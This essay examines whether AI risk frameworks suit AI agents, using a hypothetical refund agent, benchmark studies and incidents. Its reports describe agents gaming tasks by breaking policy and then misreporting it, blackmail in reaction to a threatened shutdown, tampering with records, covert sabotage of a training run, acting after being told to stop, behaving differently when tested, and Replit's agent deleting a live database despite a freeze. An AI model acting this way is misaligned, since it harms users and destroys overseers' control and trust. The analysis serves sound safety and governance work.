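# Are AI risk frameworks built for chatbots and classifiers adequate for AI agents?

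## What the older frameworks assume and what an agent changes

An AI risk framework is a standard, law, guide or company procedure for finding, rating and reducing an AI system's risks. Most frameworks now in use were written when AI systems produced an answer, a score or a label, and a person decided what to do with it. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and carrying them out through tools, so it may change a record, pay out money or send a message before anyone has checked. Companies already use agents for customer service, coding and office work, and the people who must approve these products often have only the older frameworks to guide them. How useful those frameworks are to them depends a good deal on the assumptions behind the frameworks.

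The best-known framework in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2023 for organisations that design, deploy or use AI. Its 2024 companion, the Generative AI Profile, extends it to systems that produce text, images and other content. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI. The EU AI Act, the subject of Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt's *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), is a law that sorts AI systems into risk tiers, largely by intended purpose, the use the provider specifies. Only the Act is binding. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a proposal for rating agents that companies build for themselves, describes the NIST and ISO documents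 as influential but largely voluntary.

NIST (2026) is revising the American guide and released a draft, "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", on 9 December 2026. SI stands for "super intelligence", which is now the US government's term for AI in general, not for a more powerful kind of system. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bank regulator, says in its own framework for examiners that the change of term comes from an executive order of October 2026 (OCC, 2026). The draft has a new focus on agentic and generative AI but keeps the four core functions and 72 subcategories of the 2023 version, according to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), so organisations that use the old structure can keep using it.

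### How a risk assessment works

The assessor lists the possible harms, rates each one for likelihood and severity, applies controls, and then accepts or rejects the remaining risk. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. People often calculate this by multiplying the two. A mistake with a 1 percent chance and a cost of $200 has an expected loss of $2 per case, as does a mistake with a 1 in 10,000 chance and a cost of $20,000. A small firm might easily absorb the $200 mistakes but go bankrupt after several $20,000 ones, which is a good reason to record likelihood and severity separately before multiplying them.

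Controls lower the likelihood of harm, its severity or both. The risk that remains is called residual risk. Whether it is acceptable depends on the organisation's risk tolerance, which is its readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST deliberately doesn't prescribe a level of tolerance, so the organisation, its sector or the law must set one. NIST's one firm rule is that if the risk is unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage it.

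The procedure works well for a classifier such as a bank's credit model, which uses facts about applicants to sort them into likely or unlikely to repay. The bank may lend to people who default, refuse people who would have repaid, or refuse good payers in one group more often than in another. In an invented example, the model would have rejected 8 percent of the men and 14 percent of the women who repaid past loans. These figures give the bank an error rate for each group and the gap between them. It can judge severity from the size of its loan book and the effect of a refusal on an applicant. It can then remove an input, move the cut-off or send borderline cases to a loan officer, measure again, and decide whether to accept the remaining losses and gap.

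The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written mainly for large US banks, describes the same routine in general terms. Banks should state a model's purpose, test it on data its developers did not use, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep checking it in case clients or markets change. The danger the guidance describes comes from "decisions made based on model output". A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are novel and changing fast.

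A chatbot's answer often can't be checked against a later event, so testers put a few thousand questions to the system, and graders mark the answers that are false, toxic or reveal private data. If 60 answers out of 2,000 are false, the error rate is 3 percent, and how serious the errors are depends on whether the questions were about opening hours or drug doses. The usual controls are filters, a set of approved documents from which the chatbot must answer, and a hand-over to staff. The Generative AI Profile keeps the 2023 definition of risk, as the reprint in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* shows, and adds risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. But the assessor still estimates, as the bank did, how often an output is bad and how much harm a bad one does.

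### Four assumptions, and their record before agents

Both assessments depend on the same four assumptions: the system has a bounded use, testers can sample and score its outputs, its behaviour stays stable after the test, and a person decides what to do with an output before it has any effect.

Legal scholars have found similar assumptions in legislation. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act tacitly assumes that a system can be bounded at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility is divided among clearly separate human roles. In *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework*, Fina reads the Act's article on risk management as presupposing a defined purpose, a bounded set of foreseeable misuses and a tractable range of harms. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that current rules expect firms to supervise automated systems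 and intervene, which firms can do only if they know how and why the systems are acting.

Some of these assumptions had already failed before agents arrived, most clearly the assumption that a human makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores and passed them to banks, where an employee formally granted or refused the loan. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union nonetheless treated the score itself as an automated decision under EU data-protection law. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on a factual finding that the bank drew so heavily on the score that a poor one led to refusal "in almost all cases", despite the employee's role.

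The assumption that a system's use is bounded was also shaky before agents. The Federal Reserve warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, and a general-purpose chatbot has hardly any limits on its use, since users can type whatever they like.

More careful sampling and scoring would not fix a flaw in the credit example above. The 8 and 14 percent figures come from people the bank lent to. It has no repayment record for the people it turned away, so the data can't show which past refusals were wrong. NIST also notes that people can game or oversimplify a metric, that groups may suffer harm differently, and that laboratory results may not match real use. The same chapter concedes that risks can lie dormant and grow as a system adapts, so stability was never guaranteed, even for chatbots and classifiers. A recession changes who defaults,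 and when a vendor updates the language model underneath a chatbot, last month's test no longer describes the current product.

The difference between agents and the older systems is therefore one of degree. But when one assumption failed in an older system, an assessor could usually rely on another. A loan officer could check the file if the scores were doubtful, and a reader could ignore a chatbot's wrong answer. An agent's ordinary work makes all four assumptions less reliable, so it is harder to compensate when one fails.

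### The refund agent

A hypothetical shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. All the numbers here are illustrative. The agent handles 1,000 customer tickets a day and makes about five tool calls (requests to outside software) on each, or about 5,000 calls a day. It can read tickets and account records, issue refunds of up to $200, send e-mail and close customer accounts. It issues about 300 refunds a day, so at that pace it could pay out at most $60,000 a day.

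On a typical ticket, the agent opens the complaint, looks up the account, checks earlier refunds, pays the customer and emails a confirmation. This sequence is the agent's path on the task, and each step is an action because it reads from, changes or communicates with something outside the agent. In the initial setup, no employee approves any step beforehand. A chatbot for the same shop would have told the customer how to apply for a refund, and someone in the accounts department would have decided whether to pay it.

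Whether the refund agent is really an agent, or just automated customer service with a language model inside, depends on the definition, and the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is no consensus on one. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats agency as a matter of degree, based on how complex the system's goals and surroundings are, how well it adapts, and how far it gets without supervision. On that scale the refund agent sits somewhere in the middle, well above a text classifier and well below an assistant with free use of a computer. It also fits the official US definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the two main US cybersecurity agencies, NSA and CISA. That document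 describes an agent as typically a generative model plus software that gives it tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The refund agent has discretion because nobody has written down in advance which tickets end in a payment.

### What each part of an agent changes

An agent product includes a model, the instructions, tools, memory and permissions that the shop or its supplier has put around it, and the people who use it. This is why *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency, traces risk to an agent's components, design and capabilities. IMDA calls the resulting risks "familiar", inherited from ordinary software and language models, but says that they show up differently through the new parts. Fina considers them qualitatively different. The disagreement matters less to a shop than it might seem, because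 even though a wrong refund is an old problem, the shop still has to know which part of the product could cause one and whether its tests would detect it.

**The model** reads the ticket and picks the next step. This makes it harder to assume stable behaviour, because two customers with the same complaint may get different treatment if they word it differently, and results in one setting can be a poor guide to another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude manage a small office shop. The first version sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked. A later version, with improved models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The sums are small and only a couple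 of offices were involved, so the experiment can't establish a failure rate. It does show that good results with one set of customers may be a poor guide to results with the next, and a refund agent's customers have a strong incentive to push for more money.

**The instructions** describe in ordinary language what the agent is for. They make the assumption of bounded use less reliable, and how much less depends on how the shop words them. An agent told to "Follow these nine steps and refer anything else to staff" has little discretion, while one told to "Resolve the complaint fairly within our refund policy" has a goal and chooses how to reach it. Even under the looser wording, the refund agent has a clear purpose, but the shop has no list of the ways the agent may pursue it. Fina argues that a general-purpose agent has no defined purpose, because its value lies in doing whatever the user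 needs, but that goes too far for the refund agent.

**The tools** turn text into effects, which makes an agent harder to assess by sampling and scoring its outputs. Graders could read a thousand of the agent's e-mails, find them polite and correct, and miss that forty of them confirmed a payment to the wrong account. They would have to score the tool calls as well as the text. Even that may not be enough, since a look-up and the refund that follows can each seem sensible, yet the refund can be wrong because the account record was out of date. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), another proposed framework for agents, argues that existing metrics such as fairness scores and robustness indices may suit a static model but do not capture a plan that drifts or tools that the agent chains together unsafely. This criticism is fair, but it concerns only what assessors measure and does not challenge the basic idea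 of judging risk by likelihood and severity.

Tools also let outsiders give an agent instructions. A customer may hide instructions in a ticket, and the agent then follows them as if they came from its user. This attack, called prompt injection, also works on chatbots, but a deceived refund agent can pay out money, not just write text.

**The memory** carries information from one task to the next. If the agent stores a note on Monday that a certain customer is "pre-approved", its behaviour on Thursday depends on that note, and a test on a fresh copy of the agent will never show the effect. The bank's credit model also changed over time, but mostly because the world around it did, whereas the agent's own work changes it with each ticket. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, credits NIST's framework and the ISO guidance as strong foundations but finds them less specific on this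 kind of continuing, stateful decision-making.

**The permissions** decide which tool calls the surrounding software will accept from the agent. Together, the tools and permissions determine its action space, which is everything it is technically able to do. The assumption of bounded use can fail here unnoticed, because the permissions may allow more than the stated purpose requires. The shop's agent is documented as handling refund requests, but its permissions also allow it to close accounts, and without a daily limit it could close a thousand in a day. The OCC tells examiners that they may classify risk by potential consequences, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. Under that approach, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

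Action space is separate from autonomy, which is how much the agent decides and does without a person's approval. IMDA sets out a range of arrangements, from a human approving every action, to approving only significant or critical steps, to merely observing and perhaps auditing afterwards. The organization deploying the agent can therefore choose to keep a person between its output and the effect. Human approval takes time, but skipping it can do more harm than the delay. Shavit and colleagues imagined an assistant that is told to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys a plane ticket to Japan, which its user discovers too late for a refund. The developer, the company that deployed the assistant, the user or the airline could each have prevented the purchase, and each could afterwards blame the others.

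If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per tool call, checking all 5,000 of the refund agent's daily calls would take nearly 42 hours of work. IMDA also warns that people who must approve a constant stream of actions grow tired and start to trust the machine. Checking only the 300 refunds would take two and a half hours a day.

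## The argument that outcome-based assessment misses the risk in actions

Since nobody at the shop can check all 5,000 of the agent's daily tool calls, the shop has to know in advance which of them could do serious harm. Several critics doubt that the usual kind of risk assessment can provide this. Their target is outcome-based assessment, in which the assessor rates the harms that may follow from a system's outputs or uses but doesn't list the actions that lead to them. Pieced together from separate papers, their argument runs as follows:

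1. An agent's actions often take effect before a person has looked at them.
2. How risky an action is depends on whether the agent had permission for it, whether anyone can undo it, and how often the agent gets it wrong.
3. Two agents can achieve the same results and threaten the same kinds of harm, although the actions of one are far riskier.
4. Outcome-based assessment looks only at results and kinds of harm.
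5. Therefore it can pass an agent whose actions are too risky, and the assessor has to rate the actions as well.

If the first four statements are true, the fifth follows. The trouble lies mostly with the fourth, because "outcome-based" can mean two different practices.

### Two meanings of "outcome-based"

One practice is scoring results, in which a tester gives the system a set of tasks and counts how many end well, as the graders did with the chatbot's 2,000 answers. The other is rating classes of harm, such as "financial loss", "discrimination" or "privacy breach", for likelihood and severity. A company can do either one well and neglect the other, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

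In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) object that current tests score results, and so give the same mark to an agent that bypasses authorisation as to one that follows every required step. This criticism does not apply to an assessor whose list of harms includes unauthorised payments.

Fina argues that independent risk frameworks, such as those from SaferAI and Concordia AI, remain "anchored to model level properties" because they assess what a model can do and not how an agent behaves over time. This criticism is fair when someone tests a language model once and applies the rating to every product built on it. *The risk of an AI system*, a post with no official standing on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, gives the example of a model that summarises notes in one office, ranks job applicants in another, and triggers payments in a third. The likely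 harms are lost time, discrimination and financial loss respectively, so a single rating for the model can't be right for all three uses.

Gardhouse and colleagues call a related fault in the law "artifact-centric". The EU AI Act attaches duties to particular models and systems, mainly based on their intended use or, for the most powerful models, the computing power used to train them. But an agent's risk depends on its surroundings, tools and permissions, which can change after launch, so a rating from January won't cover a tool the shop adds in March. This criticism does apply to rating classes of harm, at least when the assessor rates them only once and works from the stated purpose.

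Fina's proposed replacement, the AI Agent Risk Management Framework (AARMF), rates each risk, before and after controls, against four properties of the agent: autonomy, efficacy (how much effect it can have on the world), goal-directedness and generality. This improves on rating the model alone, but an assessor could fill in all four scores for the refund agent without noticing that it can close accounts. The case against model-level frameworks therefore doesn't yet justify listing actions. That depends on whether an assessor who looks at results and harms would miss the features of actions described above.

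### The effect comes before the review

A chatbot's error rate estimates how often readers will see false answers, and some readers will recognize them as false. When an agent issues a wrong refund, the money is already gone, and the total loss depends on how quickly the shop notices. Suppose that 1 percent of the agent's 300 daily refunds are wrong. If the shop audits refunds every evening, the agent will have made three wrong refunds before each audit, worth at most $600. If the shop audits monthly, the agent will have made about 90, worth up to $18,000. A test score that consists only of the error rate would not show this thirtyfold difference in potential loss, because the error rate is the same in both cases.

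Even a company that searches hard for incidents can be slow to find them. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had entered real outside systems without authorisation, but missed an incident from January 2026. It found that incident only after more transcripts turned up in August.

An agent may also act before it has read what it needs to know. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a founder who was closing a company asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 to send investors notice of their final payment. The agent checked the investors' names, sent all eleven notices, and only later opened a folder in which the company's lawyer had told the founder not to send the notice until she had approved the figure. A grader who read only the eleven e-mails would have had no reason to mark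 them down.

An assessor who rates classes of harm can allow for delay by giving "financial loss" a higher severity. But to decide how much higher, the assessor has to find out which tool calls someone checks and when, and that means starting to list actions.

### A good result by forbidden means

The evidence closest to the refund agent comes from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an online shop and an airline, some of whom want refunds. An agent passes mainly by leaving the company's database in the right state. Cao and colleagues reviewed the passes of three models and asked six further questions about each pass, including whether the agent had followed company policy and whether it had told the customer the truth. They then counted only the passes without a violation.

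| Model | Shop: passed | Shop: passed without violation | Airline: passed | Airline: passed without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes involved at least one violation. In the shop, Mistral's model scored higher than Kimi's on results alone but lower once violations were counted, so a buyer who compared only the pass rates would have chosen the model that was worse at following the rules.

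One fault of any size disqualified a run, and many of the faults were false statements to the customer, so agents made forbidden payments less often than these figures might suggest. On actions alone, GPT-5 broke policy in 9 percent of all its shop runs, and Mistral's model did so in half of its own. GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own, although the researchers read all 131 flagged airline cases and confirmed about 94 percent. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar result for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of 58 runs with a perfect score on a later version of the test, 48 contained at least one breach of the required procedure.

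In both studies the agent could have got the same result honestly. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 97 office tasks that an agent can finish only by breaking a rule, such as paying out money without a required second signature. The right course is to stop and report. When the rule was in an internal document, 12 openly available models broke it in 32.2 percent of runs on average. That rose to 43.6 percent when the models were told to see the task through and automatically reminded whenever they stopped early. Under the same pressure, the rate was only 8.5 percent when the user had stated the rule in the request itself. In 98.3 percent of the violations of document rules, the rule had appeared on the model's screen before it used any of the work tools, so the models hadn't overlooked the rules.

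In one run, an agent running on Google's small open model Gemma 4 12B handled a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. It tried to sign in the name of an authorised person, and the payment software blocked the attempt. After two reminders, the agent used an emergency route, even though it had just noted that the route was only for payments a bank had returned. In its final report, the agent said it had followed the documentation.

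A tester who counted finished tasks would have given this run full marks and failed the agents that obeyed the rule. This is worse than overlooking violations, because a company that selects or trains agents on such a score will favour the ones that break rules. The averages hide a wide spread, from 1 percent for GLM 5.3 to almost 90 percent for gpt-oss-120b, and the study covered no proprietary models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) found a similar range, from 0 to 62.8 percent across 12 models, when a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules.

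### Anthropic's simulated office

Anthropic published the best-known experiment on forbidden means in June 2025. Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as e-mail agents in fictional companies. The agents had access to sensitive company data and, according to the technology site The Decoder, could send messages without human oversight. In the main scenario, the agent learned from the company's e-mail that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Nobody had told the agent to do anything malicious. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a more extreme version, most models cancelled an emergency alert, which led to an executive's death.

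To commit blackmail, the agent needed only permission to read and send e-mail, which any office assistant has. A risk assessor who sampled its everyday messages would probably have found nothing wrong.

The percentages don't measure how often a real office agent would blackmail someone. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, that real deployments usually offer other options, and that the emergency-alert version was "extremely contrived". The experiment does show that an assessor can't assume an agent will use only legitimate means when those means fail.

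Later models do much better on this test, though not all of them. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has committed blackmail in it. The company now attributes most of the earlier behaviour to a gap in its safety training, which was almost entirely chat and included no tool use. That training had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but it didn't carry over to agents. A chatbot's safety rating may therefore not hold for an agent built on the same model.

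*From 8B to Frontier*, a rerun on 22 models with three scenarios, found blackmail rates of 0 or 1 percent for recent Claude and GPT models under every condition tested. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still blackmailed in 95 percent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 94 percent. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone but leaked confidential documents in 49 percent of runs, so a model that avoids one forbidden action may still take another.

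Even the zeros should be treated with some caution, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. Anthropic now counts its perfect scores from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward, but in its documentation for that model, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company declined to give full results for these scenarios. The model had so often remarked that it was in a test that Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its real behaviour.

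New scenarios also reveal new failures. In the simulation of the company closure, the founder then asked the model to clean up the company's files, which recorded a $35,000 payment to himself. In 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records every time, GPT-5.5 13 times, Claude Opus 4.8 once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. In another scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had objected to an AI training experiment, secretly replaced the key input with zeros and then reported that the run had completed successfully. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that make models fail, and tuned some of them to particular models, so these counts can't be used to rank the models. They do show that models were still failing in scenarios other than the blackmail test in the summer of 2026.

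### Actions that nobody can undo

The usual remedy for a software mistake is to roll the system back. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a rollback requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has taken consequential, irreversible steps. The refund agent's actions vary widely in how easily they can be reversed. If it closes an account by mistake, the shop can reopen it, provided the data still exist. If it issues a mistaken refund, the shop can ask the customer to return the money, but the customer may not do so. If it e-mails one customer's address to another, the shop can't undo the disclosure.

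Good intentions do not make an agent's actions safe. In one run of the company-closure simulation, GPT-5.5 worked out that the founder was hiding money and used his laptop to warn the investors while he was away, even though he had already told it to stop taking actions. If it had been wrong about the fraud, no later correction could have fully repaired the damage to him.

Outcome scores usually treat every failure alike, so they ignore whether the harm can be reversed. A severity rating for a class of harm can take permanence into account, but a class such as "financial loss" includes both permanent and temporary harms. The refund agent could make a payment that the shop recovers in a day or one that it never recovers, and a single severity score averages the two.

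### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose the refund agent gets each step wrong 0.1 percent of the time and takes five steps on a ticket. If an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, the chance of five correct steps is 0.999⁵, or about 0.995. So roughly 0.5 percent of tickets, or about five of the 1,000 a day, contain an error.

If each of N independent steps succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all of them succeed is *p*^N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that an agent with 99 percent accuracy per step has less than a 50 percent chance of finishing a run of 69 or more steps without an error. It describes the formula as only a baseline, because agents sometimes recover from errors and errors may not be independent.

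For the refund agent, such connections can't raise the number of bad tickets much. Five chances of 0.1 percent add up to at most 0.5 percent, or five tickets a day, however the errors are related. If the errors always come together, for instance because the agent opened the wrong account and every later step went wrong too, only 0.1 percent of tickets are bad, or one a day, but everything on that ticket is wrong. The true figure lies between one and five tickets a day.

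*Beyond pass@1* (2026) finds that errors at different steps do tend to occur together, and concludes that this makes failure exponentially more likely than if they were independent. For the reason just given, that conclusion can't be right if the average error rate per step stays the same, but it could be if the rate climbs during a long run. There is some support for a climbing rate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which cites a study of 2,518 runs in which an agent that had gone wrong once often never recovered and seldom noticed the error. It also warns that hard tasks may partly explain such patterns, because they cause both the first error and the later ones.

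Other evidence suggests the opposite. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, so its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete 80 percent of tasks that take about 20 minutes. Ord now thinks the risk falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that this fall may be an illusion, because agents fail early on the hard tasks and the ones still running are easier. Nobody can yet tell a shop whether its agent's tenth step is riskier than its first, so the shop will have to measure it.

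The shop should worry more about errors that are connected across tickets. Five bad tickets a day is 1,825 a year. They might be spread evenly through the year, or a faulty update to the refund policy might make the agent mishandle every ticket for almost two days and none for the rest of the year. The yearly average is the same, but on each bad day the agent could pay out up to $60,000 in wrong refunds before anyone stopped it.

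Error accumulation is a weaker argument against outcome-based assessment than it looks, because a tester who scores whole tickets measures the 0.5 percent error rate directly. Accumulation misleads only testers who measure the accuracy of single steps, or use the underlying model's accuracy, and assume the agent will be as accurate over a whole ticket. However, detecting rare errors takes a large test. With 200 test tickets, the shop has a 37 percent chance of seeing no bad ticket.

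### Objections

Any assessment that scores an agent's actions must also consider harm, because harm is what people care about and an action is only a sign that it may follow. The same $200 refund is right for one customer and wrong for the next, so a score for "issue refund" means little until somebody works out who loses and how much. Scoring actions can still be useful because actions are easier to observe than harm. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that developers know an agent's possible actions in advance and that its actions are directly observable, whereas the state of the world is often hard to define or observe. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and wants to limit how many steps an agent may take on its own, but the point also applies to refunds. The shop can see every refund immediately in its payment log, but it may not learn for months that the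 agent turned away a customer with a good claim.

Defenders of the general frameworks have a good case that these already ask about context and have room for a list of actions. Even critics of the older approach agree that organisations can adapt NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and *AI Security Priorities* recommends this so that companies don't duplicate their controls. The Futurium post likewise accepts that the EU AI Act takes the area of use into account. Several of the critics are also promoting frameworks of their own, which gives them a reason to find gaps. But a framework that has room for a list doesn't necessarily require one. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), which presents itself as a complement to the NIST and ISO documents, observes that they set objectives and controls but prescribe no single way to govern an agent's growing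 autonomy while it runs. An assessor who lists the agent's actions would be sure to notice the account closures, but one who follows the same general framework in good faith without a list might miss them.

Some harms involve no single bad act, and a list of actions will miss them. The refund agent might pay 30 percent of claims from customers who write fluent English and 22 percent of equally good claims from customers who don't. Each decision may look defensible on its own, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares the results for the two groups, as the bank did with its credit model. Over-reliance is similar, because staff check the agent a little less each month and no tool call records the change. In Fina's own worked example for the AARMF, people may slowly substitute a simulated companion for real company, although no single message harms them. There is no good reply to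 this objection, so the assessor has to go on measuring outcomes.

An agent may make 5,000 tool calls a day, but the assessor only needs to list the kinds of action it can take. The refund agent has five, from reading tickets to closing accounts. Nobody could list every possible action of an agent with free use of a computer, and two proposals try to deal with this. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* has the assessor rate broader capabilities instead of separate actions. *AURA* (2025) still scores actions, but stores the score for each action in its context so that assessors can reuse it. Both save work but lose some accuracy. Rating a capability such as "make payments" treats a $5 refund the same as a $200 one, and a stored score may be out of date when the agent's surroundings change.

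### How much of the argument survives

Agents don't make the older methods obsolete. Assessors can detect unfair treatment of a group only from results, and they can't rate an action without some idea of the harm it might do. But an assessor who has scored results and rated classes of harm still doesn't know enough to approve an agent.

The evidence for this argument is strongest when agents use forbidden means, because tests that looked only at results passed agents that had broken the rules. On delay and reversibility, the critics rely more on reasoning than on data. A careful assessor could include both in a conventional rating of harms, but only after finding out what the agent can do. For the refund agent, that means listing five actions. An assessor who started from the harms of a refund service would be most likely to leave out the last, closing accounts.

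## Try the framework on failures that have already happened

Documented failures are a fairer test than the invented refund agent, because anyone can invent an agent whose dangers show up in a list of actions. A company can take an incident from another firm, fill in its own framework as if the failure had not yet happened, and see whether the result would have given any warning. Traders similarly back-test a strategy by running it on past prices before risking money on it.

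### How to back-test a framework

1. Choose an incident with an account from someone directly involved, and note what the parties dispute.
2. Pick a cut-off date before the failure. Write down what an assessor could have known by then, such as the agent's permissions, the product's documentation and earlier incidents. Leave out anything later or undated.
3. Fill in the old assessment for the product's stated purpose.
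4. Fill in an action-level assessment. List each kind of action the agent could take, and for each one ask how it could go wrong, who would have to approve it and whether anyone could undo it.
5. For each assessment, write down the control the assessor would have asked for, and check whether it would have stopped the failure.
6. Ask whether ordinary access control (rules on who may do what in a computer system) or change management (rules for reviewing and releasing changes to live systems) would have produced the same control. If so, the incident is no argument for a new AI framework.

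The fifth step matters most. Almost any assessment of a product with a database will include "data loss", so naming the right harm proves little. The assessor must also have identified a control that would have prevented or limited the harm.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* is useful for the fourth step because it sorts failures by whether the agent itself performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool it relies on malfunctions. An assessor who asks about all three for every action is less likely to consider only the kind that was in the news.

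Unless the company has published its own risk assessment, both entries have to be reconstructed, and it is easy to make the old one too weak. A fair version includes every harm a careful assessor would have thought of at the time.

### Replit's coding agent, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app for it with Replit's coding agent. Replit markets its service to people who can't program. By SaaStr's account, the agent could change the app's code and run commands directly on its live database. The test version of the app used the same database. Lemkin also had no way to discuss plans with the agent without the risk that it would change something.

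The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that on 18 July Lemkin complained that Replit's agent had been covering up bugs all day with invented data and reports. The agent then deleted the live database, erasing 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. At the time, Fortune (2025) reported, the project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but by 19 July a rollback had worked.

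An assessor with a cut-off date of 17 July could have known about Replit's rollback features. Replit (2025) had announced previews of saved checkpoints and a "time travel" feature in May, and its quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, explained that a rollback also reversed changes to the database. It would have been harder to discover that the test and live versions shared a database. The forum thread *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data* includes a user's explanation that Replit didn't directly allow separate databases for development and live use, but the thread has no clear date, so the assessor couldn't use it under the second step. The assessor could still have tested for a shared database by adding a dummy customer in the test version and looking for it in the live one.

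The old assessment would have started from the app's purpose, storing business contacts, and listed faulty code, a privacy breach and data loss as risks. The assessor would probably have rated data loss as unlikely but severe, and asked for a backup. Replit's method for restoring the data worked, so the old assessment would have helped here by limiting the damage to a weekend of disruption.

An action-level assessment would have gone further by listing "delete records" as something the agent could do to live data without anyone's approval. The obvious control, giving the agent a separate copy of the database, would have prevented the deletion. The freeze couldn't prevent it because it was only an instruction. Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, and on 20 July he wrote that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. Seconds later, he reported, the agent broke the freeze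 again. Similarly, if the shop tells its refund agent never to close an account but leaves the permission in place, the agent's action space stays the same.

Within 72 hours Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that new apps would have separate development and live databases, with the agent restricted to the development one by default. He also promised one-click restore, a planning-only mode, and access for the agent to Replit's documentation so that it would stop giving wrong advice about recovery. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app does get its own live database. Rollbacks now leave the database alone by default, and users must tick an extra option to restore the development database as well. An assessor who relied on the 2025 guide would therefore be wrong about what a rollback can undo.

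Software teams have long kept test and live systems separate, so a professional developer hardly needs an AI framework to think of this control. But Lemkin wrote that it had never occurred to him that the test and live databases would be the same one. Customers like him, who buy the product because they have no developer, could learn this rule from a list of actions.

### Amazon's Kiro agent, December 2025

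In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system, and a service went down. The *Financial Times* reported the outage in February 2026. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, four people familiar with the matter said the outage lasted 13 hours and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

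Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It calls the interruption brief but gives no duration. The Decoder reports that Amazon described the involvement of AI tools as "a coincidence", arguing that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

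Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree more about blame than about events. Neither disputes that engineers were using an AI tool or that the tool had the permissions it needed. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

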